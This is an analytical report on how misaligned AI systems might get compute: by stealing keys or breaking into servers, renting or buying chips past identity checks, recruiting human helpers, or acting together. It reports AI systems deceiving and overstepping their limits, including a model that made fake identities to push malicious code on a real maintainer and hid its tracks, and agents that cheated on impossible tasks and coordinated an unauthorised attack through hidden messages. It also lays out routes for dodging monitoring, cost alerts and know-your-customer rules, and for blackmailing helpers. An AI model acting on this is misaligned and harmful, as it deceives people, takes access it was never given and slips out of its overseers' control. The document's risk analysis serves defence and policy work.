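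Amazon reported a similar campaign the next month. Its decoys had recorded agents that appeared to run on ARTEX, a free program for testing network security that criminals had adopted. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the attackers used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, and Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining". People ran this campaign too. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that Amazon could not confirm the agents' claimed successes outside its decoys.

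A misaligned system could use the same methods to get work done, but they would not always help it spread. If it used someone else's model, it would not be running a new copy of itself. A stolen key to the service that sells access to the misaligned model would be more useful, because it would let the system run extra copies of itself on its developer's chips. The developer could cancel the key once it noticed the theft, but it might have trouble telling requests made with the stolen key from the customer's ordinary ones.

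### Staying unnoticed

Defenders have some advantages at this stage. In ROME's case, a firewall caught a misbehaving AI system even though nobody had set it up to look for one. During a test on 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI reports that the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

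Running a stolen copy also leaves more traces than reading a stolen file. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use, new programs for running models, and network scanning. To find suitable machines, a system would probably have to probe many addresses, and some would belong to decoys like Symantec's. The copy then has to keep running to be useful, which gives the machine's owner more chances to find it.

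A hacked company might also notice the cost. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, sixteen would cost $29,000 to $46,000 a month, and a small company that saw this on its cloud bill would probably investigate. A company already renting 10,000 chips would be paying more than $18 million a month. Sixteen more would add less than 0.2 percent to its bill, and it might not notice them unless it checked what each chip was doing.

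If the victim owns the machines, there may be no bill to reveal the extra use. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found an attacker using a model on somebody's unprotected server, and points out that such a server has no usage limit and sends no invoice. The owner would have to notice the extra electricity or the slower service. Air and colleagues add that their agents moved and installed the weights in many different ways, and that large transfers and model servers are routine at organisations that work with AI. A defender therefore could not rely on looking for a single pattern.

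Attackers may also gain access before some owners of compute notice them. The FBI found that some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The owner of a large cluster can employ people to watch it day and night, but a university laboratory with sixteen chips might not learn of an intruder until days later.

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its research platform for weaknesses. It fixed several that it found, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Network owners have an advantage over attackers because they can let a model examine every setting without having to hide. But someone still has to make the repairs, and a small organisation may not have anyone to do it.

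It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more as the models improve. AISI has used its ranges to measure attacks on networks without active defences, which it plans to add to future tests. For now, I trust the defenders' case for the largest data centres but doubt it for the small servers that could each run one copy of an AI system.

### What better data-centre security would change

Much of the necessary security work is familiar. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they do not need access, keep track of what is connected and who owns it, and fix flaws within hours. It also advised them to protect administrators' accounts and make sure they could cut off a compromised system while keeping critical services running. In a data centre, these measures would make it harder for an AI system to break in and easier for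 the owner to remove it from the chips it had reached.

Data centres that hold the weights of a dangerous model could also limit how fast data leaves. If the servers could send out only 1 gigabyte an hour, copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 42 days. The limit would suit services that produce text better than those that produce images or video, which take up much more space. It would also have to cover every way data can leave, including administrators' connections and backups.

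Good security at the companies that own most of the world's AI chips would make it much harder for a misaligned system to seize thousands of chips at once, which would limit harms that require a large amount of work. It would do less to stop such a system from surviving, because smaller owners outside China hold about a quarter of AI chips, enough for about 250,000 groups of sixteen, and some of those owners will have weak security.

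Defences against outside intruders also do little to stop an AI system that people have already given access. ROME could divert chips without stealing a password because its developers had placed it on the training servers and let it run code. Data-centre owners would have to limit each agent to the chips and connections its task requires, and monitor how it uses them. If they use other AI systems as monitors, they will need some reason to trust those systems, especially if the monitors run on the same model as the agents they are watching.

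## Could AI systems buy or rent compute?

A misaligned AI system could buy or rent compute instead of breaking into a data centre. It would need to earn or steal the money, have an identity that sellers accept or a person to act for it, and find a seller with spare chips. If it bought chips, it would also need somewhere to keep them.

### What tests of purchasing skills found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The institute tracks progress on 11 of these tests, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute, and keeping it running there. RepliBench's tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

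The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on the 11 self-replication tests, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The five best models then did better at obtaining compute and money than at the later steps. The AI Security Institute still thought models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in those conditions.

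The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces the institute's results for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which both scored highly on tasks related to obtaining compute. It also concludes that current models cannot reliably pass the identity checks they would face when renting cloud computing. Both findings can be true because a model can do well on most tasks in a group and fail the one that involves an identity check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also lists identity checks among the main remaining gaps, along with installing copies that last and getting past realistic security.

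All these results come from models more than a year old. Newer models did much better at the copying step in Palisade's tests, at least on easy targets. The 2025 results may also understate how well the newest models would handle a seller's forms and questions.

### Earning the rent

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Segerie (2024) argued that people who worry about AI give too little attention to systems that copy themselves and adapt. He thinks money would be one of the main factors in whether such systems could spread. If a chip costs $1 an hour to rent and an AI system can reliably earn $1 an hour with it, the system can keep itself running. If it earns more, it can pay for further copies, which earn money in turn. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks they might then persist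 like an endemic virus.

At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, the sixteen H100s needed to run one copy of a 1-terabyte model would cost $40 to $64 an hour. If that copy worked on twenty tasks at once, each task would have to bring in $2 to $3.20 an hour to cover the rent. Few human professionals work for so little, so covering the rent looks easy.

However, the system would compete with other AI systems as well as with people. A reply to Segerie's post points out that companies can themselves rent chips and sell the work of AI agents. As more companies do this, the price of AI work should fall, or the price of compute should rise, until little profit is left. A misaligned system that sold ordinary work would then earn roughly what its chips cost.

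A system's profit margin would strongly affect how fast it could grow by renting compute. If a system had ten copies, each earning 10 percent more than its rent, and spent all the profit on renting more chips a month at a time, it would take about four years to reach 1,000 copies. With a profit of 50 percent it would take about a year, and with no profit it would never grow. A system might keep a high profit if it were better than any model on the market or did work that legitimate sellers refuse to do. It might also steal money, since the amount it could steal would not depend on the market price of AI work.

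AI systems could hold money more easily than they could earn it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) notes that people can create cryptocurrency accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves. This could suit AI agents, because ordinary finance assumes that a human owns each account. But cryptocurrency is still little used for payments, and the paper asks its supporters for quantitative evidence that agents would benefit from it. The paper also warns that combining agents with cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents", though it considers which such threats are realistic an open research question.

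People are also giving agents more ways to move money. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents make transactions, such as trades and transfers, rather than only read and analyse data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check whether the tools worked as claimed.

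None of this shows that an AI system can pay for its own compute. The cryptocurrency mining in the ROME and Symantec cases used hardware that somebody else paid for. If mining on rented AI chips earned more than the rent, the chips' owners would have good reason to mine with them instead of renting them out.

Money is probably a weak barrier to running a few copies, since a capable system could cover the $350,000 to $560,000 a year per copy with one successful fraud. A thousand copies would cost $350 million to $560 million a year, which would require either a large business or a long run of large thefts, and both would attract attention.

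### Finding an identity or a human front

Sellers may ask a customer for identity documents, a payment card or proof that a company exists. Meeting these requirements takes some skill, so newer models may succeed more often. But no government issues passports to AI systems, so even a more skilled system would have to deceive the seller, use somebody else's identity or get a person to deal with the seller for it.

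According to Grey and Segerie, a model tested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pretended to be a person with impaired vision to get someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A person who signs a contract for half a million dollars' worth of computing takes a much larger risk than someone who solves a puzzle, and would expect payment or have some other reason to help, such as sympathy for the system.

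Paid helpers would make the identity barrier much weaker but create new risks for the system. A helper could keep the money, talk to the police or make a mistake that leads investigators to other helpers. The system could tell each helper very little, but someone would still have to answer if the seller asked what the chips were for.

A system that already works for a company may not need a false identity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists permission to open online accounts and to start financial transactions among the features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control. An agent with these permissions can order cloud computing in the company's name. The provider's identity check will succeed because the customer is real and pays its bills. Only the company is well placed to notice that the agent ordered chips nobody wanted, so its spending limits and approval rules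 matter more here than the provider's checks.

### Sellers, and a place for the hardware

The five largest chip owners could refuse suspicious customers, but smaller companies outside China own about a quarter of the world's AI compute. They use some of it and rent out the rest. One participant in the debate about Segerie's post reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. Those 24 chips are enough for one copy of a 1-terabyte model. This is a single, unverified report, so it does not show how common such sellers are.

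When an AI system rents compute, the provider keeps control of the chips. If the provider learns that its customer is a misaligned AI, it can cancel the account and switch the machines off. The system could protect itself by renting from several providers, but it would then have to meet each one's requirements and keep paying for spare capacity.

Buying chips removes this weakness, since the buyer decides what runs on them. Sixteen H100s at their release price would cost about as much as renting them for 12 to 19 months. Someone would also have to receive, install and power the servers, and replace parts that fail. Many data centres rent space to customers who bring their own machines. Such a site would provide power and cooling, but its operator could still cut off the electricity.

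The need to handle hardware is a firm barrier today for an AI system without human helpers. It is a much weaker barrier for a system with helpers, because sixteen chips fit in an ordinary office building. A site with 16,000 chips would need staff, and it would be hard to hide that it was a data centre.

### Know-your-customer rules in late 2026

In a know-your-customer check, a seller finds out who a buyer is before supplying chips or cloud computing. The newest legal rules for these checks come from US export law. They are meant to keep computing power from China and certain other countries, so they would affect AI systems only by accident.

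Before November 2026, US controls applied mainly to chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rules covered renting less clearly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that export rules did not apply to companies providing computing capacity, because they ship nothing to the user.

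By May 2025, the US government was worried about rented chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement from that month about cloud providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Under the statement, supplying chips to such a provider is a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

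On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule that directly addresses renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from the restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work.

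Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses or is unable to answer, that counts as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the data centre still will not provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also covers indirect access, for example through a customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

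The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but it is an interim rule and the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access.

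A misaligned AI system could rent enough compute to run a few copies of itself and stay far below these limits, since 750 H100s could run 46 copies of a 1-terabyte model. The threshold also counts only computing power supplied to companies from restricted countries, so a Canadian-owned company in Canada could rent much more, even if an AI system made all its decisions. The required checks establish who owns a customer, so they could miss a dangerous AI system that the customer was running.

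Still, the rule has some value against misaligned systems. Unlike the rules Ansari compared, it covers computing power used to run models as well as train them, except for the recommendation software of shops and social media companies. If data centres respond by keeping better records of who owns their customers, investigators looking for an AI system behind a front company could start with those records. To stop the purchase itself, governments would have to require checks on much smaller customers from every country, and sellers would have to ask what the chips are for.

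### What chip smuggling suggests

US export controls have already tested sellers' checks against determined human buyers. Smugglers have continued to get chips into China despite the 2022 US ban. A common worry is diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country makes a seemingly lawful purchase and then passes the chips on to a forbidden country.

The US government's actions suggest that its early controls let some chips be diverted. It published guidance on preventing diversion in May 2025. Its November 2026 rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Katten, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate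 evasion, and may restrict their exports to the United States or put parties on a trade blacklist.

These measures do not show how many chips got past the controls, because smugglers conceal their sales and Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of AI compute excludes smuggled chips. Controls that let some chips through can still do a lot of good if they force buyers to pay more, wait longer and settle for fewer chips.

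In some ways an AI system would have an easier task than a smuggler. It could run on sixteen chips, whereas a Chinese company needs thousands to train a frontier model. It could use chips in any country, including rented ones, so it would not have to move anything across a border. In smuggling cases, a seller's best warning sign is a link to a restricted country, and an AI system might not have one.

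People who smuggle chips into China have advantages that a misaligned AI system would lack. They have passports, companies and warehouses, and their customers are established businesses that can pay. Once the chips reach China, US officials cannot seize them. A misaligned system would have no such refuge unless a government chose to shelter it. Many sellers who would break a trade rule for a good price might still refuse to supply a system they knew was trying to take power from humans. Sellers could refuse for that reason only if they knew what they were supplying, so the smuggling record is better evidence about buyers who hide their identity than about how sellers would treat an AI system they recognised.

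### Could anyone block the purchases?

People replying to *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* disagreed about how hard it would be to stop an AI system from paying for compute. One critic expects self-replicating systems to live at the fringes of society, constantly resisting attempts to find and shut them down. They would have far less compute than the leading AI companies, and would also have to fool the police if they began spending serious amounts of money. The critic worries more about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people will deploy on purpose. Later in the debate, the same side argued that it might be hard to prevent AI systems from committing crimes to raise money, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute.

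Others replied that a system with money could use paid intermediaries and front companies, and that there are too many untracked chips to keep it from getting any. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, some countries might keep looser ones to attract business. But these participants did not expect such a system to get 5 percent of the world's chips or to match a well-funded company. They thought its position would get worse as governments became more careful with new chips.

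The second group has the better argument about small purchases. Sellers in every country would have to identify the real customer behind each rental of sixteen H100s to keep one copy from running on rented chips, and the new US rule is not designed to do this. Refusing payment in cryptocurrency would not help if a front company could pay from an ordinary bank account. Governments could make small purchases harder, but the system would need only one careless seller to survive.

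The critics have a stronger argument when they say that growth makes a system easier to find. A system running 1,000 copies of itself would spend at least $350 million a year renting compute. It could divide the spending among many front companies to make each purchase less conspicuous, but it would then need more directors, bank accounts and plausible businesses, and investigators who exposed one company might find links to others. A more capable system would presumably manage this better. Police have struggled to eliminate some criminal hacking groups completely, which shows that small, separate cells can last, but this is weaker evidence that an organisation could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on chips without attracting suspicion.

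The participants also disagreed about what would happen if governments decided to slow AI development. The critics thought that governments able to agree on a major slowdown could also agree to cut off the supply of chips to rogue systems. One opponent answered that this might be considerably harder than stopping company projects, which are easier to track and shut down because they need human employees. The opponent guessed that powerful rogue systems might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to work.

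## Could AI systems persuade people to give them compute?

Someone who has chips, or permission to order cloud servers, can give an AI system compute without hacking. They might do it because the system's work is valuable, because it has lied about what the chips are for, because it pays or threatens them, or because they want it to keep running. Each motive calls for a different defence. Training staff to recognise lies, for example, won't help if a manager gives a system more chips because the system earns the company money.

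### Being useful

Carlsmith argues that people may keep using a system they suspect is misaligned, because its help may be very valuable and a company that gives it up may fall behind rivals that keep theirs. The company also gets much of the profit from using the system, while the rest of the world bears much of the risk.

A misaligned AI system that writes most of a company's software would not have to persuade anyone to give it more compute. If a few odd lines in a log led a manager to suspect it of hiding something, the manager would have to weigh that evidence against the months of delay that would follow if the company stopped using the system. The manager may well decide to keep it running and monitor it, and order more chips in the meantime because there is more work to do.

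Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a mild example of a worrying model staying in use. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the US government imposed export controls on the model in June 2026 over national security concerns, and Anthropic suspended access. By 30 June, the government had lifted the controls and a limited group of approved US organisations could use it again. The case is weak evidence of how people would treat a model they suspected of seeking power.

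An AI system could get far more compute by being useful than by stealing it, especially once whole industries depend on the system. But its owner can still withdraw this compute, and the system has to use most of it for the owner's work. To use chips for its own purposes, the system would need some that its owner did not control.

### Servers in an ally's name

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how human allies could provide AI systems with compute. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and assumes for the sake of argument that they work together to overthrow humanity. He expects people to create most of these systems for profit. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

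People could still shut down the data centres where most of the copies ran, so the systems would want what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers safely. He suggests that they could recruit people by deceiving them, blackmailing them or sincerely promising them better treatment once AI systems were in charge. The systems could give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property. The site would officially belong to a human, so authorities might find it very hard to recognise the danger.

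A published reply to this scenario argues that it is unlikely that anyone could quickly put hundreds of millions of AI workers to use, because somebody has to organise their work and many products need physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval. It also argues that rivalry between the United States and China would shape events long before such systems existed. Governments would probably help pay for the first such systems and might house them in fortified sites with their own power supplies. People who feared a foreign rival might then knowingly give AI systems the protected site they needed, without being manipulated.

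The reply still describes an AI takeover as plausible and suggests that the argument doesn't depend on so many copies. Karnofsky also describes a smaller version, in which one system hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and then recruits a few allies. To outsiders, this might look like some people renting servers to run a trading business.

Both versions assume that AI systems could recruit people, and Karnofsky calls his account speculative. Researchers have since measured how well AI systems persuade people, though with much easier requests.

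### How persuasive AI systems are

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

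The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the four best in each expert group. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid to research them. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
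| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

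The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

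In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants from the fourth experiment got a new £1 bonus, and their earlier conversation with the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

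### From a donation to a server

Giving up part of a £1 bonus is very different from helping a misaligned AI system. The researchers provided the money, the charity was respectable and the decision took a moment. Someone who rented sixteen H100s for an AI system would owe $29,000 to $46,000 a month, might be breaking the law and would have to keep helping for months. An effect that disappears in less than five months would not keep them helping unless the system kept talking to them. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or strengthen it.

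The participants had also signed up for paid surveys and were willing to chat with a stranger. Outside a survey, many people would ignore a stranger's first message. Some websites and messaging services check who opens an account, which would make it harder for an escaped system to reach people. A deployed system could reach people more easily because its users already come to it, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

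But a system looking for helpers doesn't have to persuade the average person. If one copy running on sixteen H100s held twenty conversations at a time, each lasting 14 minutes, it could hold about 2,000 a day. If one person in 10,000 agreed to rent servers for it, it would find a helper about every five days.

The AI system would also have asked 9,999 other people, any of whom could report it. It might reduce this risk by starting with harmless topics and making its request only to people who seemed lonely, greedy or sympathetic. The experiments didn't test whether AI systems can identify such people, and this ability may matter more for recruitment than the average effect.

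Money and threats could make up for weak persuasion. Threats, like payments, could expose the system, since a threatened person has a strong reason to seek help. They would work better on someone who had already broken the law for the system and could not report the threat without confessing. A system might therefore pay someone for a small illegal favour and later threaten to expose them. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might also threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AI systems. These people control far more compute, but they have security staff and lawyers to turn to.

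### False identities and a software maintainer

An AI system has already tried to deceive real people to achieve a goal. On 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic from a test in which models had to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

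After its first attempts at the challenge failed, Mythos 5 turned to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the model proposed a change containing malicious code and looked up the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created several false identities to pressure one of them. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one fake account claimed to have checked the code and found nothing harmful, and another thanked the first for its independent review.

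When someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The effort lasted 34.5 hours. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert.

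Mythos 5 was trying to solve its challenge, not to get compute, but the same method could provide compute because malicious code in a popular project runs on the computers of everyone who installs it. An AI system could also use false identities to request computing time, with one account posing as a researcher and another as a colleague who vouches for the work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible by permitted means, and nobody had told the models to leave real people alone. However, Mythos 5 sometimes took such actions even when it had the information it needed to solve the challenge properly.

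It was at first unclear whether the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, but for bad reasons. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants.

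The researchers then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as sixteen pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. Even with all sixteen, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

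Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The difference between models was larger in Anthropic's own replays, where Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

These results make direct questions a poor test of whether a system will deceive people. Reading a system's reasoning may not be enough either, because, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, a model that convinces itself its victims are simulated can make a harmful plan look acceptable to whoever is monitoring it.

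### Users who want a model to keep running

People may also support an AI system without being deceived or paid. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, despite further protests.

The first protest led OpenAI to keep using compute to run GPT-4o, which it had planned to drop. GPT-4o did not have to organise anything, and there is no good evidence that it tried to. A system that set out to gain supporters could presumably do more to encourage them.

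The campaign is much weaker evidence about misaligned systems. Its members wanted a product back and took no legal risk by asking for it. They had no reason to think that GPT-4o was seeking power, and many might have changed their minds if they had. OpenAI still withdrew GPT-4o in the end, and supporters could not run it themselves because OpenAI kept the weights.

Supporters of an open-weight model could run it without the developer's permission. A thousand people could rent sixteen H100s by each paying $29 to $46 a month, which people who already pay for a chatbot could afford. Unless a government had banned the model, they could do this openly and legally. Their copy might serve only its users, but if the model were misaligned, they would be giving it compute that the developer could not take away.

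### Approval by several people

Large amounts of compute are harder to get by persuasion because several people usually have to agree. For a company to set aside 16,000 chips for a new purpose, someone would have to approve the cost and someone would have to assign the machines, and other teams would ask why they had lost capacity. If five people had to agree and an AI system had an independent 50 percent chance of persuading each, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

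In practice, their decisions would not be independent. An engineer who believed the system's story would repeat it to colleagues, and a busy executive might approve the request because the engineer had approved it. A company could make the approval process more protective by requiring at least one person to decide without talking to the system or relying on its summaries. It could also limit how much the system may write in support of a request. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such a limit removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but the AI was still as persuasive as they were.

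An AI system that lies to people to get compute also risks exposure. Someone who rented servers for what they thought was medical research might cancel the contract and call the police after learning the truth. The more people the system deceives, the more likely one of them will find out.

Exposure would do much less to change the minds of people who already knew what they were helping. An owner who tolerates a suspicious system because it makes money has already accepted some risk, and a committed supporter may dismiss the accusations. Such people would still have trouble providing thousands of chips without their colleagues noticing or objecting, but running a single copy takes only sixteen, which one of them could rent or own without asking anyone.

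## Would many misaligned systems work together?

A misaligned AI system would find it easier to get chips if other systems helped it. One system could share a stolen password, for example, and another could pay the rent on a server. But the systems might also compete for the same chips. Whether they cooperate or compete depends partly on whether they are copies of one model or different models.

### Copies and different models

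Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same flaws. If a certain kind of task leads one copy to break rules, it will probably lead others to break them too.

Copies of the same model may still compete for chips. If their goal is to make one company as rich as possible, a copy would lose nothing by giving its chips to another copy that could use them better. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, each might try to get the chips for itself. Two copies that needed the same sixteen H100s would then be rivals, despite having identical weights.

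Different models are more likely than copies of one model to have different goals. If two of them broke into a cluster that could hold only one, they might fight over it, or one might report the other to the owner. A model that a company had deployed could report a rival at little risk, and might gain the company's trust by doing so. An escaped model that reported a rival would risk leading investigators to the computers it was running on. The two might instead agree to divide the available chips. No court would enforce their agreement, so each would need another reason to keep it, such as expecting to need the other's help again.

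However, AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a method that leads one model to seek power may lead others to do the same. Models from competing companies might therefore pursue different goals but all have a reason to weaken human control.

### How numbers could hurt humans

More systems can make more attempts. If each of 700 systems had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a guarded cluster, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one would succeed. If the systems shared what they learned, all 700 could then use the same way in.

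Large numbers of AI systems are also dangerous if many turn against humans at the same time. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a future in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software and would fight any wars. Few people would understand these activities in detail, so humans would rely mostly on other AI systems to notice and correct bad behaviour. If one system misbehaved, the rest could stop it or alert people.

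Christiano worries that this protection could disappear all at once. As long as a takeover is impossible, even a system that wants one has reason to behave well, because the others would stop it. Once the systems could succeed by acting together, rebellion might become worthwhile for all of them at the same time.

He compares the situation to a human revolt, which can settle into either of two stable states. Each system obeys if it expects the others to obey, but has less to fear from rebelling if it expects them to rebel. For example, a system that would lose nine times as much from a failed rebellion as it would gain from a successful one should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90 percent. That chance depends mostly on how many others join, so a small change in expectations could have a large effect.

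A war could cause such a change by making it harder for people to notice and respond to problems. A few systems might also start misbehaving, which would make human control look weaker and encourage others to follow. Systems that could talk to one another might agree that it was time to defect. Christiano thinks obedience becomes less stable as takeover gets easier, because fewer systems have to defect before the others expect a takeover to succeed.

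He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent". He thought humanity would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned against it. His argument applies to a world that depends much more on AI, and it requires the most capable systems to have a similar flaw.

### How numbers could help humans

If misaligned systems compete, some of the effort they could put into fighting humans goes into fighting one another. An AI system that takes over a server might change the passwords to keep rivals out, or delete a rival's files to make room for its own.

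Competition would probably be mild at first. Smaller chip owners outside China have enough chips for about 250,000 groups of sixteen, so 1,000 copies scattered among them would rarely meet. But if only 1 percent of those groups were easy to break into, the copies would be competing for 2,500 groups and would meet much more often.

A larger group also has more members who might make a mistake or inform on the others. If each of 1,200 systems had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would be about 6 in a million. But copies of one model may not make independent decisions. If training makes one copy ignore the wrongdoing of others, the rest will probably ignore it too.

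Some systems might also fail early, while people can still correct them. Christiano thinks a system that only wanted to control its own computer for 30 seconds might do something strange with only local effects, which would be useful evidence of its flaw. People could then look for the same flaw in similar systems, with help from AI systems they had good reason to trust.

### The attack on Hugging Face

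In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

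The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and ran the agents in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

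Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them worked out that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

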